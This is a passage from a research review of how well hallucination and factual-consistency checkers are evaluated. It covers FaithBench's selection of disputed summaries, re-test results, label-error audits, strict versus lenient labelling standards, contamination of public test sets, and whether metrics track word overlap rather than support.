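*FaithBench* tests detectors on summaries by language models from 2023 and 2024, but the summaries aren't a random sample. Bao and colleagues started with Vectara's leaderboard, for which dozens of models had summarized the same passages. They chose ten of these models and ran five detectors on their summaries. The detectors were a T5 trained on NLI data, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as prompted judges. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. The researchers kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, removed noisy passages, and had people label the remaining 660 summaries.

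Some of the passages were also designed to cause mistakes. One kind combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, so that a summarizer may merge the two people into one.

GPT-4-Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, at 57.7%. GPT-4o scored 56.3%, MiniCheck's three smaller models between 50.5% and 55.0%, and HHEM-2.1-Open 51.4%. Bao and colleagues describe these results as "near 50%", which sounds as though checkers can do little better than guess on modern summaries.

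The selection alone can produce scores like these. Suppose that five detectors are each right about 80% of summaries and make their mistakes independently. When they split three to two, the majority is right 80% of the time. Three of the five detectors are right in those cases and two in the rest, so their average accuracy on these summaries is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. The detectors are no worse than before, but the selection has removed all the summaries that they unanimously judged correctly.

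In this simple case, a sixth detector with independent mistakes would still be right 80% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo and the MiniCheck models were not used to select the summaries, and they did poorly too. The chosen summaries must therefore be difficult for checkers in general, or have disputable labels. Bao and colleagues caution that their rankings may not hold for other summaries. The generators' hallucination rates may not hold either. People found an unwanted hallucination in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries in *FaithBench*, but that rate applies to passages where detectors disagreed rather than to ordinary documents.

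### The 2025 re-test

Tamber and colleagues ran the same checkers on four datasets, which makes the difference between ordinary and selected summaries easier to see. The first dataset contains summaries from AggreFact's newest group of summarizers. The second and third, RAGTruth's summaries and the meeting summaries, come from language models released in 2022 and 2023. The fourth is *FaithBench*.

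They tested each checker on whole summaries and on separate claims, which Llama-3.3-70B extracted. For claims, a summary is consistent only if every claim passes. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy for whole summaries, followed by the one for claims:

| Checker | AggreFact, newest | RAGTruth | Meetings | *FaithBench* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 / 73.9 | 52.8 / 67.9 | 57.4 / 56.1 | 50.3 / 62.8 | 58.3 / 65.2 |
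| TrueTeacher | 77.6 / 71.8 | 61.6 / 56.5 | 57.4 / 58.5 | 53.3 / 59.8 | 62.5 / 61.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 / 73.2 | 64.4 / 67.7 | 69.4 / 60.9 | 52.6 / 66.7 | 65.8 / 67.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 / 74.3 | 79.4 / 73.3 | 78.8 / 76.9 | 55.7 / 60.1 | 73.5 / 71.2 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6 / 77.3 | 83.2 / 74.6 | 75.6 / 69.2 | 63.3 / 67.4 | 76.2 / 72.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4 / 75.9 | 85.1 / 75.7 | 81.6 / 75.2 | 62.5 / 65.3 | 77.4 / 73.0 |

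The first three columns are the best evidence on how well the classifiers transfer to the errors of language models. TrueTeacher, trained on the errors of T5 summarizers, does well on summaries from BART, PEGASUS and T5, but scores 16 points lower on RAGTruth and 20 points lower on the meeting summaries. AlignScore falls by a similar amount. The score of MiniCheck-7B, whose synthetic training examples imitate the errors of language models, hardly changes. GPT-4o does slightly better on both sets of language model summaries than on the older ones.

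Language models' summaries aren't necessarily harder to check than those of the systems they replaced. A checker can lose a lot of accuracy on the newer summaries, but this seems to be largely due to the checker. The checker's size may be part of the reason, although TrueTeacher is larger than MiniCheck-7B and did much worse.

Every checker in the table scores much lower on *FaithBench* when it judges whole summaries. GPT-4o, for example, falls from 85.1% on RAGTruth to 62.5%. The drop can't be attributed to newer generators alone, because the examples were also selected differently.

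Checking separate claims helped every checker in the table on *FaithBench*, and HHEM gained most. Given the number of summaries in each class, its balanced accuracy and F1 scores together imply the two underlying rates:

| HHEM-2.1-Open on *FaithBench* | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summaries | About 97% | About 8% | 52.6% |
| Separate claims | About 73% | About 60% | 66.7% |

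When given whole summaries, HHEM accepted nearly all of them. One false detail in an otherwise accurate paragraph apparently lowered the score very little. Averaging causes the same problem in SummaC. HHEM can flag the detail when it scores each claim separately, but it then also rejects about a quarter of the consistent summaries.

Part of the gain may come from how *FaithBench* chose its articles. It selected those on which HHEM's verdicts on whole summaries conflicted with other detectors' verdicts. Checking claims changes HHEM's verdicts, which partly removes the effect of this selection. But AlignScore, which was not used in the selection, also gained 12.5 points. Results on the other three datasets are mixed. MiniCheck-7B did worse on all three when it checked claims. So did both prompted models, although Tamber and colleagues used a different prompt for claims, which may explain some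 of the decline.

### Showing the judge labelled summaries

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, a much more effective method for *FaithBench*. Each article in the benchmark has summaries by ten language models, and people have marked the errors in all of them. To judge one summary, FaithJudge gives a language model the article and the other nine summaries, with the marked words, their labels and the relevant parts of the source.

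With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. o3-mini caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations (81%) and accepted 176 of 203 consistent summaries (87%). Combining several models by majority vote didn't beat o3-mini alone. Adding more labelled summaries to the prompt mainly raised the share of hallucinations caught, while the share of consistent summaries accepted fell slightly.

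The examples probably help by showing the judge how strict the annotators were, and they may also contain the answer. If annotators have already marked the same confusion between two people in summaries from three other models, the judge only has to recognize that mistake in a fourth summary.

This makes FaithJudge useful for ranking new language models on a fixed set of articles. Tamber and colleagues compared its ranking of the ten models with the ranking from human labels. FaithJudge put six of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, while Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard got 16 wrong. But a company that wants to check an answer about a new document has no labelled answers about that document, so it can't use the 84.0% to predict how well its own checker will work.

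The method also worked on other tasks. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% with an ordinary prompt to 85.1% on RAGTruth's descriptions of businesses, and from 81.6% to 85.4% on its question-answering task.

### Natural errors and long sources

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues moved from summaries to answers based on retrieved passages in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model released in 2024. People labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence is unsupported. To get enough errors, Chen and colleagues chose questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, but they didn't alter the answers.

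They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each of three datasets and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge. The measure is F1 for hallucinated answers:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Fine-tuned Mistral | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | GPT-3.5, instructed to answer wrongly | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth, questions | Natural | 0.671 | 0.617 |
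| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.694 |

The fine-tuned model had training examples from the same dataset each time, so the gap between the first row and the others doesn't come from a change of domain. Models told to answer wrongly seem to produce text with a recognizable style. This is another reason to doubt near-perfect scores on HaluEval, such as HALT-RAG's 0.98 on HaluEval's questions. F1 depends on how common errors are, and half of HaluEval's answers are wrong compared with 29% of RAGTruth's, but that difference alone couldn't explain a gap of more than 0.3.

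TRIVIA+ also has much longer sources than RAGTruth. They average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Every checker that Chen and colleagues tested did worst on the long ones:

| Checker | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |

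On long sources, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell twice as much as the plain prompted model's. Text generated from long sources may also contain fewer errors, which would lower F1 even for an equally good checker, and the labels may contain more mistakes, since people struggle to read long sources too. But these effects would apply to both checkers, so they can't easily explain why one fell so much further.

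*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) uses still longer and more varied sources, such as science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. It tests how six automatic scores, including AlignScore and MiniCheck-7B, respond to edited text. Such tests can reveal weaknesses in a checker, but they don't measure how many of a current model's natural errors it would catch.

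### Other domains and languages

A single checker's accuracy varies more between kinds of text than it usually does between generations of the model that wrote the text. Bergeron and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores as a judge on the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The scores range from 60.9% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, to 89.1% on REVEAL, which contains steps in a language model's reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also did worst on ExpertQA and best on REVEAL.

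Some small checkers do especially poorly on structured data. Huang and Lane tested several on RAGTruth's business descriptions, whose sources are database records. The F1 for unsupported sentences was 0.29 for AlignScore, 0.49 for MiniCheck-7B and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini, a prompted model. LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same dataset, reached 0.72. Huang and Lane think that AlignScore flags so many correct sentences because its training data contained no such records, and that MiniCheck-7B benefits from the broader training of the language model it was built from.

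Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini write 4,500 summaries for patients from artificial menstrual-health records. They turned each record into short statements listing its fields and values, then used a BERT model trained on general and medical NLI data to check each claim in the summary against these statements. This is a sensible way to compare prompts, but it doesn't show that the checker works on such text because, as Ayadi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet compared its results with experts' judgments.

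For languages other than English, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, offer results on language models from 2025. They took questions about Wikipedia articles whose correct answers appear word for word in the article. GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to include a plausible error and marked what it had changed. They then trained a classifier with 140 million parameters for each language on the correct and altered answers, and ran it on new answers by five language models. These are the shares of answers in which it flagged at least one token:

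| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito (Qwen), 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito (Llama), 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Language models probably make more errors in Icelandic, but the classifiers may also be less accurate there, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference. If a classifier wrongly flagged 16% of correct answers in Icelandic and 1% in English, a model that never made a mistake would appear to hallucinate 16 times as often in Icelandic as in English. Thoresen and Smart warn that false positives may inflate the rates for languages with less training data.

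Another possible weakness of their training data is that all the correct answers copy the article's words, while a language model rewrote the wrong ones. A classifier could partly learn to treat copying as support and rewording as error, and then flag correct answers that a model had paraphrased. The classifiers did well on held-out examples in Danish and German, with an F1 of about 0.87 for unsupported tokens, but those examples have the same pattern.

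*Halluscoring 2026* (2026) describes a competition in hallucination detection and answer verification for Arabic, in which at least one team's entry concerns Islamic knowledge.

### Which generators have human-labelled tests

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tests a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, along with five other methods, on 600 answers by small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The DeBERTa model's AUC was 0.584, not far above guessing, and it gave nearly all answers a score of about 0.9. On questions from Natural Questions, its AUC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Because the answers came from small models, the benchmark's recent date isn't enough to show that these results apply to larger ones.

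These numbers are weak evidence of how well the classifiers judge faithfulness. HalluScan appears to label answers as hallucinated by matching them to reference answers, not by having people compare them with a source. Two of its three question sets test general knowledge and normally come without a source passage. An answer can be factually wrong in ways an entailment model cannot detect. Also, only five of the 200 answers in the science set are wrong, so the results on that set are very uncertain.

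The evidence for different generators now looks like this:

| Generators | Released | How researchers decided which outputs were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, GPT-2, BART, PEGASUS, T5 | By 2020 | Human labels (AggreFact) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B | 2022–2023 | Human labels (RAGTruth) |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 7B | 2023–2024 | Human labels (TRIVIA+), answers only |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini, Command R | 2024 | Human labels (*FaithBench*), difficult summaries only |
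| SmolLM2, StableLM 2, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | 2024 | Apparently reference answers (HalluScan) |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | A medical NLI model |
| Qwen3, Gemma 3, Cogito | 2025 | A classifier trained on synthetic errors |

A checker supplied the verdicts for the 2025 models in the last two rows, so those results can't show whether a checker was right. TRIVIA+ (May 2026) and Huang and Lane's benchmark (October 2026) contain no labelled outputs from 2025 or 2026 models. People who use a checker on the newest models therefore have to extrapolate from results on GPT-4o and other models from that period, or label some outputs themselves.

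Coverage of 2024 models is also more limited than the table suggests. *FaithBench* has only short passages, mostly about 100 to 400 words, and includes only summaries on which detectors disagreed. A random sample of GPT-4o's summaries would be more useful for estimating how many errors a checker will miss in practice.

### Why scores fall

Newer outputs differ from older ones in several ways at once, and a lower score could come from any of them.

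The decline on CNN/DailyMail is most likely due to subtler errors, since ChatGPT and an NLI model not trained on summaries both lost accuracy there. Huang and Lane found that GPT-5-mini entirely missed a quarter of about 10,000 stretches of text that people had marked as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 sorted these misses and attributed most of them to mistakes in the human labels. The most common real misses were overgeneralizations, followed by unsupported details and facts assigned to the wrong person or thing. Nobody checked this sorting by hand, so the proportions are rough.

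On whole summaries in *FaithBench*, HHEM accepted about 97% of the consistent ones and missed nearly all the errors. Failure to recognize paraphrase can't be its main problem there, because that should make a checker reject faithful text. The low thresholds on XSum suggest that such rejections do happen, and paraphrase might be the main problem for another checker.

The outputs have also become longer. In Huang and Lane's data, the BBC summaries by older systems average 21 words, while the language model summaries average 101 in *FaithBench* and 124 in RAGTruth. When more correct sentences surround an error, a single score for the whole summary is less likely to reveal it. HHEM does better when it scores claims separately, which suggests that this effect is large. Splitting summaries into claims is a relatively easy fix, although it also produces more false alarms.

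Whether rarer errors lower a score depends on the measure. Take again a checker that accepts 90% of supported claims and catches 60% of unsupported ones:

| Share of claims that are unsupported | Balanced accuracy | F1 for unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.34 |

The checker is equally good in both rows. Rarer errors therefore can't directly explain the drops in AggreFact or in the 2025 re-test, which both use balanced accuracy, but they can easily distort a comparison based on F1. Of the older BBC summaries that Huang and Lane tested, 91% contain a hallucination. A program that flagged every one of these summaries would have an F1 above 0.9, higher than MiniCheck-7B's 0.88. PsiloQA, the detector that flags far too much, had the best result.

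Finally, researchers may change what counts as an error. The original *FaithBench* results counted a summary as hallucinated if any annotator labeled part of it unwanted or questionable, and as consistent if its only additions were benign. Tamber and colleagues used the majority's labels and left out the questionable and benign cases. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.5% with the same basic prompt, while HHEM-2.1-Open and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck barely changed. The benchmark had also grown from 66 articles to 75, so the new labeling rule may not account for all of GPT-4o's gain. Even if it does, six points is much less than the 23-point gap between GPT-4o's scores on *FaithBench* and RAGTruth.

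The rule for what counts as a hallucination has a larger effect on how often a generator seems to hallucinate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on *FaithBench* is 49% if only unwanted hallucinations count and 84% if questionable and benign ones count too. In medicine, studies have reported hallucinations in 15% to 35% of clinical notes. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) objects that these studies usually treated anything beyond the literal source as an error, although doctors are expected to draw conclusions from what a patient tells them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) focuses on such ambiguous cases.

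## How far the benchmark labels can be trusted

A benchmark score measures how often a checker agrees with the people who labelled the test claims. If a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as a mistake, so some of the error in the earlier results comes from wrong labels. People also disagree about what "supported" means, and a checker can score well under one definition and poorly under another.

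### How wrong labels cap a score

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test claims are truly unsupported, and that annotators mislabel 5% of the claims in each class. These are invented numbers:

| | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Truly supported (900) | 855 | 45 |
| Truly unsupported (100) | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 860 | 140 |

A perfect checker accepts 855 of the 860 claims labelled supported (99.4%) but flags only 95 of the 140 labelled unsupported (67.9%), for a balanced accuracy of 83.6%. If half the claims were truly unsupported, the same 5% label error rate would give it a score of 95%. When unsupported claims are rare, a few supported claims mislabelled as unsupported make up a large part of the "unsupported" class.

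A checker can score above the cap only by repeating the annotators' mistakes, which it might do if it was trained on labels from the same annotators.

### Two audits

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 14 datasets for *Verifying the Verifiers*. The datasets were the eleven in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench. They worked as follows:

1. A language model looked at each claim without its source and discarded the ones that nobody could verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't identify what "this" is. The step removed about 42% of the claims, and removing near-copies of the source took out another 3%.
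2. Four language models checked a balanced sample of 1,749 of the remaining claims. The researchers kept the 40% on which at least one model disagreed with the human label.
3. Another model graded the reasoning behind the disagreeing verdicts, which left 344 claims with reasoning that seemed complete and sound.
4. Two of the researchers examined each of these claims, which took about four minutes per claim.

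The researchers found 117 mislabelled claims (6.7% of the sample) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). The language model was clearly wrong on only 68. One ambiguous claim, from a football report, was supported only if the reader knew that "United" and the "Red Devils" were the same club. The researchers' own first-round judgments matched on just 52.4% of the claims.

They then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims and scored nine models again. These are the top six, by macro F1:

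| Model | Before | After | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 | 6 |

Every model's score rose by at least seven points, so a good part of the apparent model error came from the labels. Seo and colleagues concluded that small trained checkers can still improve, mainly on claims that need several steps of reasoning. Cleaner labels also made progress easier to see. Before the cleaning, their own small checker, ClearCheck, scored 73.6, almost the same as MiniCheck-7B. Afterwards, ClearCheck scored 83.8 and MiniCheck-7B scored 81.2.

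MiniCheck-7B's fall from second to fifth is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label review tends to favor prompted language models. The researchers reviewed a label only if one of four language models disputed it, so nobody reviewed a label that only MiniCheck-7B disputed. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models probably dispute many of the same labels. The reviewers also judged a model's reasoning instead of labelling each claim from scratch, which may have led them to agree with the model more often.

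Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the claims first and hadn't checked all of them by hand. The problem is also much worse in some datasets than in others. Their sample from AggreFact-CNN, the CNN/DailyMail summaries in LLM-AggreFact, began with 47 claims labelled unsupported and ended with 21. A perfect checker that accepted the other 26 would catch 45% of the claims originally labelled unsupported, so its balanced accuracy couldn't exceed about 72%. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, and some of the 26 are ambiguous rather than mislabelled. But Hobbs and Hinson report that the six published systems with the best average scores get between 64% and 68% on this dataset, so much of the remaining error could come from the labels.

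ExpertQA may have a similar problem. The same six systems all score between 59% and 61% on it, which is odd for systems that reach about 90% on some other datasets. On the cleaned ExpertQA claims, MiniCheck-7B's macro F1 was 78.8 and o1's was 83.8. These scores use macro F1 rather than balanced accuracy, and the first filter kept under 40% of ExpertQA claims, so the gain doesn't come from corrected labels alone. Still, the gain suggests that many ExpertQA claims are unclear or badly labelled.

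The other audit, by Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, covered four of the datasets in *TRUE*. They took 160 examples from each and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 label them. Two of the researchers then relabelled the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label. Unlike the reviewers in the later audit, they saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict. These are the shares of wrong labels they found:

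| Dataset | Task | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% |
| BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues | Summarization | 16.9% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 6.2% |

Some of the original BEGIN labels were plain mistakes. One source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "unsupported". A fifth of the sampled labels were wrong, so a change of one or two points on BEGIN means little, such as the small drop that Steen and colleagues measured.

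On the corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The AUC of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on other examples from the same four datasets fell from 0.84 to 0.80, dropping it from second place to eighth out of nine. A similar DeBERTa model first trained on NLI data fell only from 0.93 to 0.91 and came second. The correction procedure also favors language models. Nahum and colleagues corrected a label only where GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had together disagreed with it, so every corrected label matched the pair's combined verdict. The procedure misses any wrong label that the pair agreed with, so the true error rates in the samples could be higher.

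### Strict and lenient readings

Correcting mistakes doesn't settle the ambiguous cases, because people apply different standards to them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* gives the example of a summary that says Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. According to the source, he got his first green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986.

On a strict reading, the claim of six Masters wins is unsupported, because the source mentions six green jackets but doesn't connect them to the Masters. On a lenient reading, the claim is supported, because the checker may add the well-known fact that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so six jackets mean six wins.

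*TRUE* adopts the strict standard to keep annotators' own knowledge out of their labels. This standard also suits uses where the source has special authority, such as a contract. The argument for leniency is that no document states everything its readers know, and a checker that flags every harmless addition soon annoys people. But lenient annotators have to decide which knowledge counts as common. A golf fan and someone who has never watched golf would label the Nicklaus claim differently, even if both followed the same instructions.

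Many benchmarks leave the choice to their annotators or set their own rules for it. *FaithBench* uses the labels "benign" and "questionable". In TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues label "supplementary" sentences separately and count them as faithful.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* introduces VeriGray, a benchmark that gives these cases a category of their own. If D is the source, E is outside knowledge and s is the sentence, then s is *Out-Dependent* when

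$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{and}\quad D \cup E \vDash s$$

The source entails the sentence only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to find a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact. Knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge, but the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, the meaning of "Red Devils" could be vocabulary to a football fan and outside knowledge to anyone else.

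VeriGray has 2,044 sentences from summaries of *FaithBench* passages. Some of the summaries are by GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, so VeriGray is one of the few human-labelled tests to include models from 2025. Of the sentences, 74% are faithful, about 15% are unfaithful and 9% are Out-Dependent. Fewer than 1% are ambiguous because of their wording.

For GPT-5, 6% of sentences are unfaithful and another 16% are Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate is therefore 6% if these doubtful sentences all count as supported and 22% if none do. For Qwen3-8B, 32% of sentences are unfaithful, so the way doubtful sentences are counted probably matters most for the better models.

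The same choice can change a detector's score dramatically. Take 100 sentences in GPT-5's proportions, with 78 clearly supported, 16 doubtful and 6 clearly unfaithful. Two hypothetical detectors make no mistakes on the clear cases, but one accepts all the doubtful sentences and the other flags them all. Their balanced accuracies would be:

| Detector | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
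| Accepts the doubtful sentences | 64% | 100% |
| Flags the doubtful sentences | 100% | 91% |

The first detector scores badly on strict labels because it catches only 6 of the 22 "unsupported" sentences. The second detector's score suffers less on lenient labels because its 16 false alarms are a small share of the 94 "supported" sentences. A benchmark with strict labels and few clear errors will therefore make a lenient detector look much worse than it is.

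Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found an extreme case of this mismatch. They collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and labelled an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference answer or included a false detail. They used an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on NLI data to check whether the reference answer entailed each model's answer. On the 300 answers by Llama 3 8B, the T5 rejected 155 correct answers and accepted one hallucinated answer. By the strict standard, many of those rejections would be right, because the answers added true information that wasn't in the reference. The mismatch should be smaller when the source is a whole document, because reference answers are often very short.

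Prompted judges are also sensitive to the standard. With a prompt that asked for faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 made 144 false alarms on 300 answers by Mistral 7B and missed no bad answers. With a prompt that asked for factual correctness and explained that missing information isn't automatically an error, GPT-5.4 made 40 false alarms and missed 17 bad answers. Tests with a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini, indicated that the change came from the stated standard rather than the prompt's length or structure. Claude Opus 4.7 made 46 mistakes with the first prompt and 44 with the second, so models also differ in how they interpret an unclear instruction.

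### Detector scores without the doubtful cases

VeriGray also makes it possible to ask how detectors do when nobody is arguing about the standard. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* leaves out the doubtful sentences and scores detectors on the rest. The acceptance rates here follow from the other two columns:

| Detector | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the annotators' web pages | 95% | 72% | 83.6% |
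| GPT-5 | 94% | 71% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 65% | 79.3% |
| Lynx, a trained detector with 70 billion parameters | 94% | 39% | 66.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 96% | 26% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 21% | 60.4% |

MiniCheck-7B missed about three quarters of the unfaithful sentences, and ambiguity about outside knowledge can't explain those misses. Some of its low scores on hard summaries must therefore be due to its own errors. The comparison may make GPT-5 look better than it is, because GPT-5 was one of five models that the annotators used to find possible mistakes in their labels. But DeepSeek-R1 wasn't one of the five, and it also did far better than MiniCheck-7B.

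When the prompted models had to assign VeriGray's full set of categories, they identified few of the Out-Dependent sentences and labeled most of the others faithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* suggests that the models fail to detect when they are relying on their own knowledge. Giving GPT-5 the relevant web pages made its Out-Dependent labels more often correct but didn't help it find more of these sentences.

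One practical use of the categories is to accept only the sentences that a detector labels *explicitly* supported (roughly, those that paraphrase the source) and have a person check the rest. With GPT-5 and the web pages, over 60% of sentences were accepted this way, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated.

### What a classifier learns from mixed standards

Classifiers often train on data labeled by two different standards. MiniCheck, for example, combines ANLI, where many labels depend on outside knowledge, with stricter synthetic data, where a claim is usually labeled unsupported if one necessary sentence is removed from the source.

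Suppose a classifier can't tell two groups of borderline claims apart, and its training data labels a share q of them supported. If it gives them all the probability p, its average training loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p = q. If 60% of the labels are lenient, the classifier learns to score all these claims at about 0.6. They pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.7, so the threshold ends up deciding which standard applies. If the datasets differ in style, the classifier could instead learn to be lenient with text that resembles one and strict with text that resembles the other. A developer would have trouble noticing this from an average score.

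Seo and colleagues' results on the 159 ambiguous claims show that a prompted model is easier to adjust than a trained classifier. GPT-4o accepted about 85% of these claims with a plain prompt and about 62% when the prompt included nine worked examples. A trained classifier has no prompt to edit, so changing its standard usually means moving the threshold or retraining it.

Plain labelling mistakes can also bias a classifier trained on them. Among the examples where Nahum and colleagues' corrected labels differed from the originals, 58% were supported according to the corrected labels, but their fine-tuned DeBERTa classified only 36% as supported. They think the model predicted support too rarely because too few claims in the flawed training data were labelled as supported. When they reversed the training labels that contradicted language models' most confident predictions, the AUC of their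 fine-tuned models rose by up to 4%. Reversing the same number of labels at random didn't help.

When Chen and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels to the training data for TRIVIA+, mistakes that depended on the example, as human mistakes usually do, hurt detectors significantly, but random mistakes did not. TrueTeacher's finding that random label changes did little harm to its student models may therefore make training on imperfect labels look safer than it is.

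### Public test sets and familiar data

LLM-AggreFact's test labels are public, so a checker may also score well because its training data included them. Hobbs and Hinson say they can't rule this out for the models inside their system, GauntletScore, or for any other system on the leaderboard.

To avoid tuning the system to the test, GauntletScore's developers chose its rules on the benchmark's development data, froze the system and ran the test once. It scored 80.1% on the development claims they had used to build it, 79.3% on fresh development claims and 79.5% on the test, so their tuning seems to have inflated the score very little. But this comparison can't detect whether labels leaked into the underlying models, because those models might have seen both the development and test sets.

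Even a small leak could change which system ranks first, because the top five published systems are within one point of each other. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide. For AggreFact-CNN alone, which has only 57 claims labelled unsupported, the interval runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

Nahum and colleagues argue that a model that had memorized their datasets would tend to reproduce the wrong labels rather than contradict them. This suggests a rough test for contamination, which is to check whether a model's answers match the original labels unusually often on claims where those labels are plainly wrong.

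Another problem arises when developers train and test a detector on two parts of the same dataset, as is common with RAGTruth, which was also used to train HHEM. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's training set. On the official test set of 2,700 outputs, it caught 79% of the hallucinated ones, and 81% of its flags were right. The model hadn't seen those outputs, but they come from the same dataset and the same kinds of task as its training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would do on another company's data.

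*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that hallucinations are much more common in RAGTruth's descriptions of businesses than in its other two tasks. A detector could therefore improve its overall score just by recognizing business descriptions and flagging them more often. Reporting balanced accuracy separately for each task would remove that benefit, but a detector trained on similar outputs would still have an advantage.

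## What the scores respond to besides support

Even if every benchmark label were right, a checker could score well without judging support. Supported claims tend to share more words with their source than unsupported ones, so a checker that mostly measures overlap will often be right. Some checkers do respond to features other than support. NLI models can label many pairs from the hypothesis alone, and a T5 checker gave chatbot replies lower scores for containing "I".

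### Overlap, corrections and rewrites

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) examined six metrics: the convolutional version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck's Flan-T5 model, the question-answering metric QuestEval, a GPT-4 judge, and UniEval, a T5 model that answers yes/no questions about a text's quality.

Researchers trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features, such as how many word pairs and names the summary shares with the source, and how much shorter it is. On datasets it wasn't trained on, the network did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC and UniEval, and it beat all three on summaries of dialogue. AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4 did better than the network. A similar network predicted the metrics' own scores, and its predictions had moderate to strong correlations with the actual scores, weakest for UniEval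 and GPT-4.

Ramprasad and Wallace point out that this doesn't prove the metrics rely on overlap. Faithful summaries overlap more with their sources, so even a perfect metric's scores would be partly predictable. They therefore measured how the scores changed when summaries were edited. People had corrected a set of unfaithful summaries with as few edits as possible, and GPT-4 rewrote the unfaithful versions in ways that shouldn't affect the facts, such as paraphrasing them, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good metric's scores should change with the corrections but not with the rewrites.

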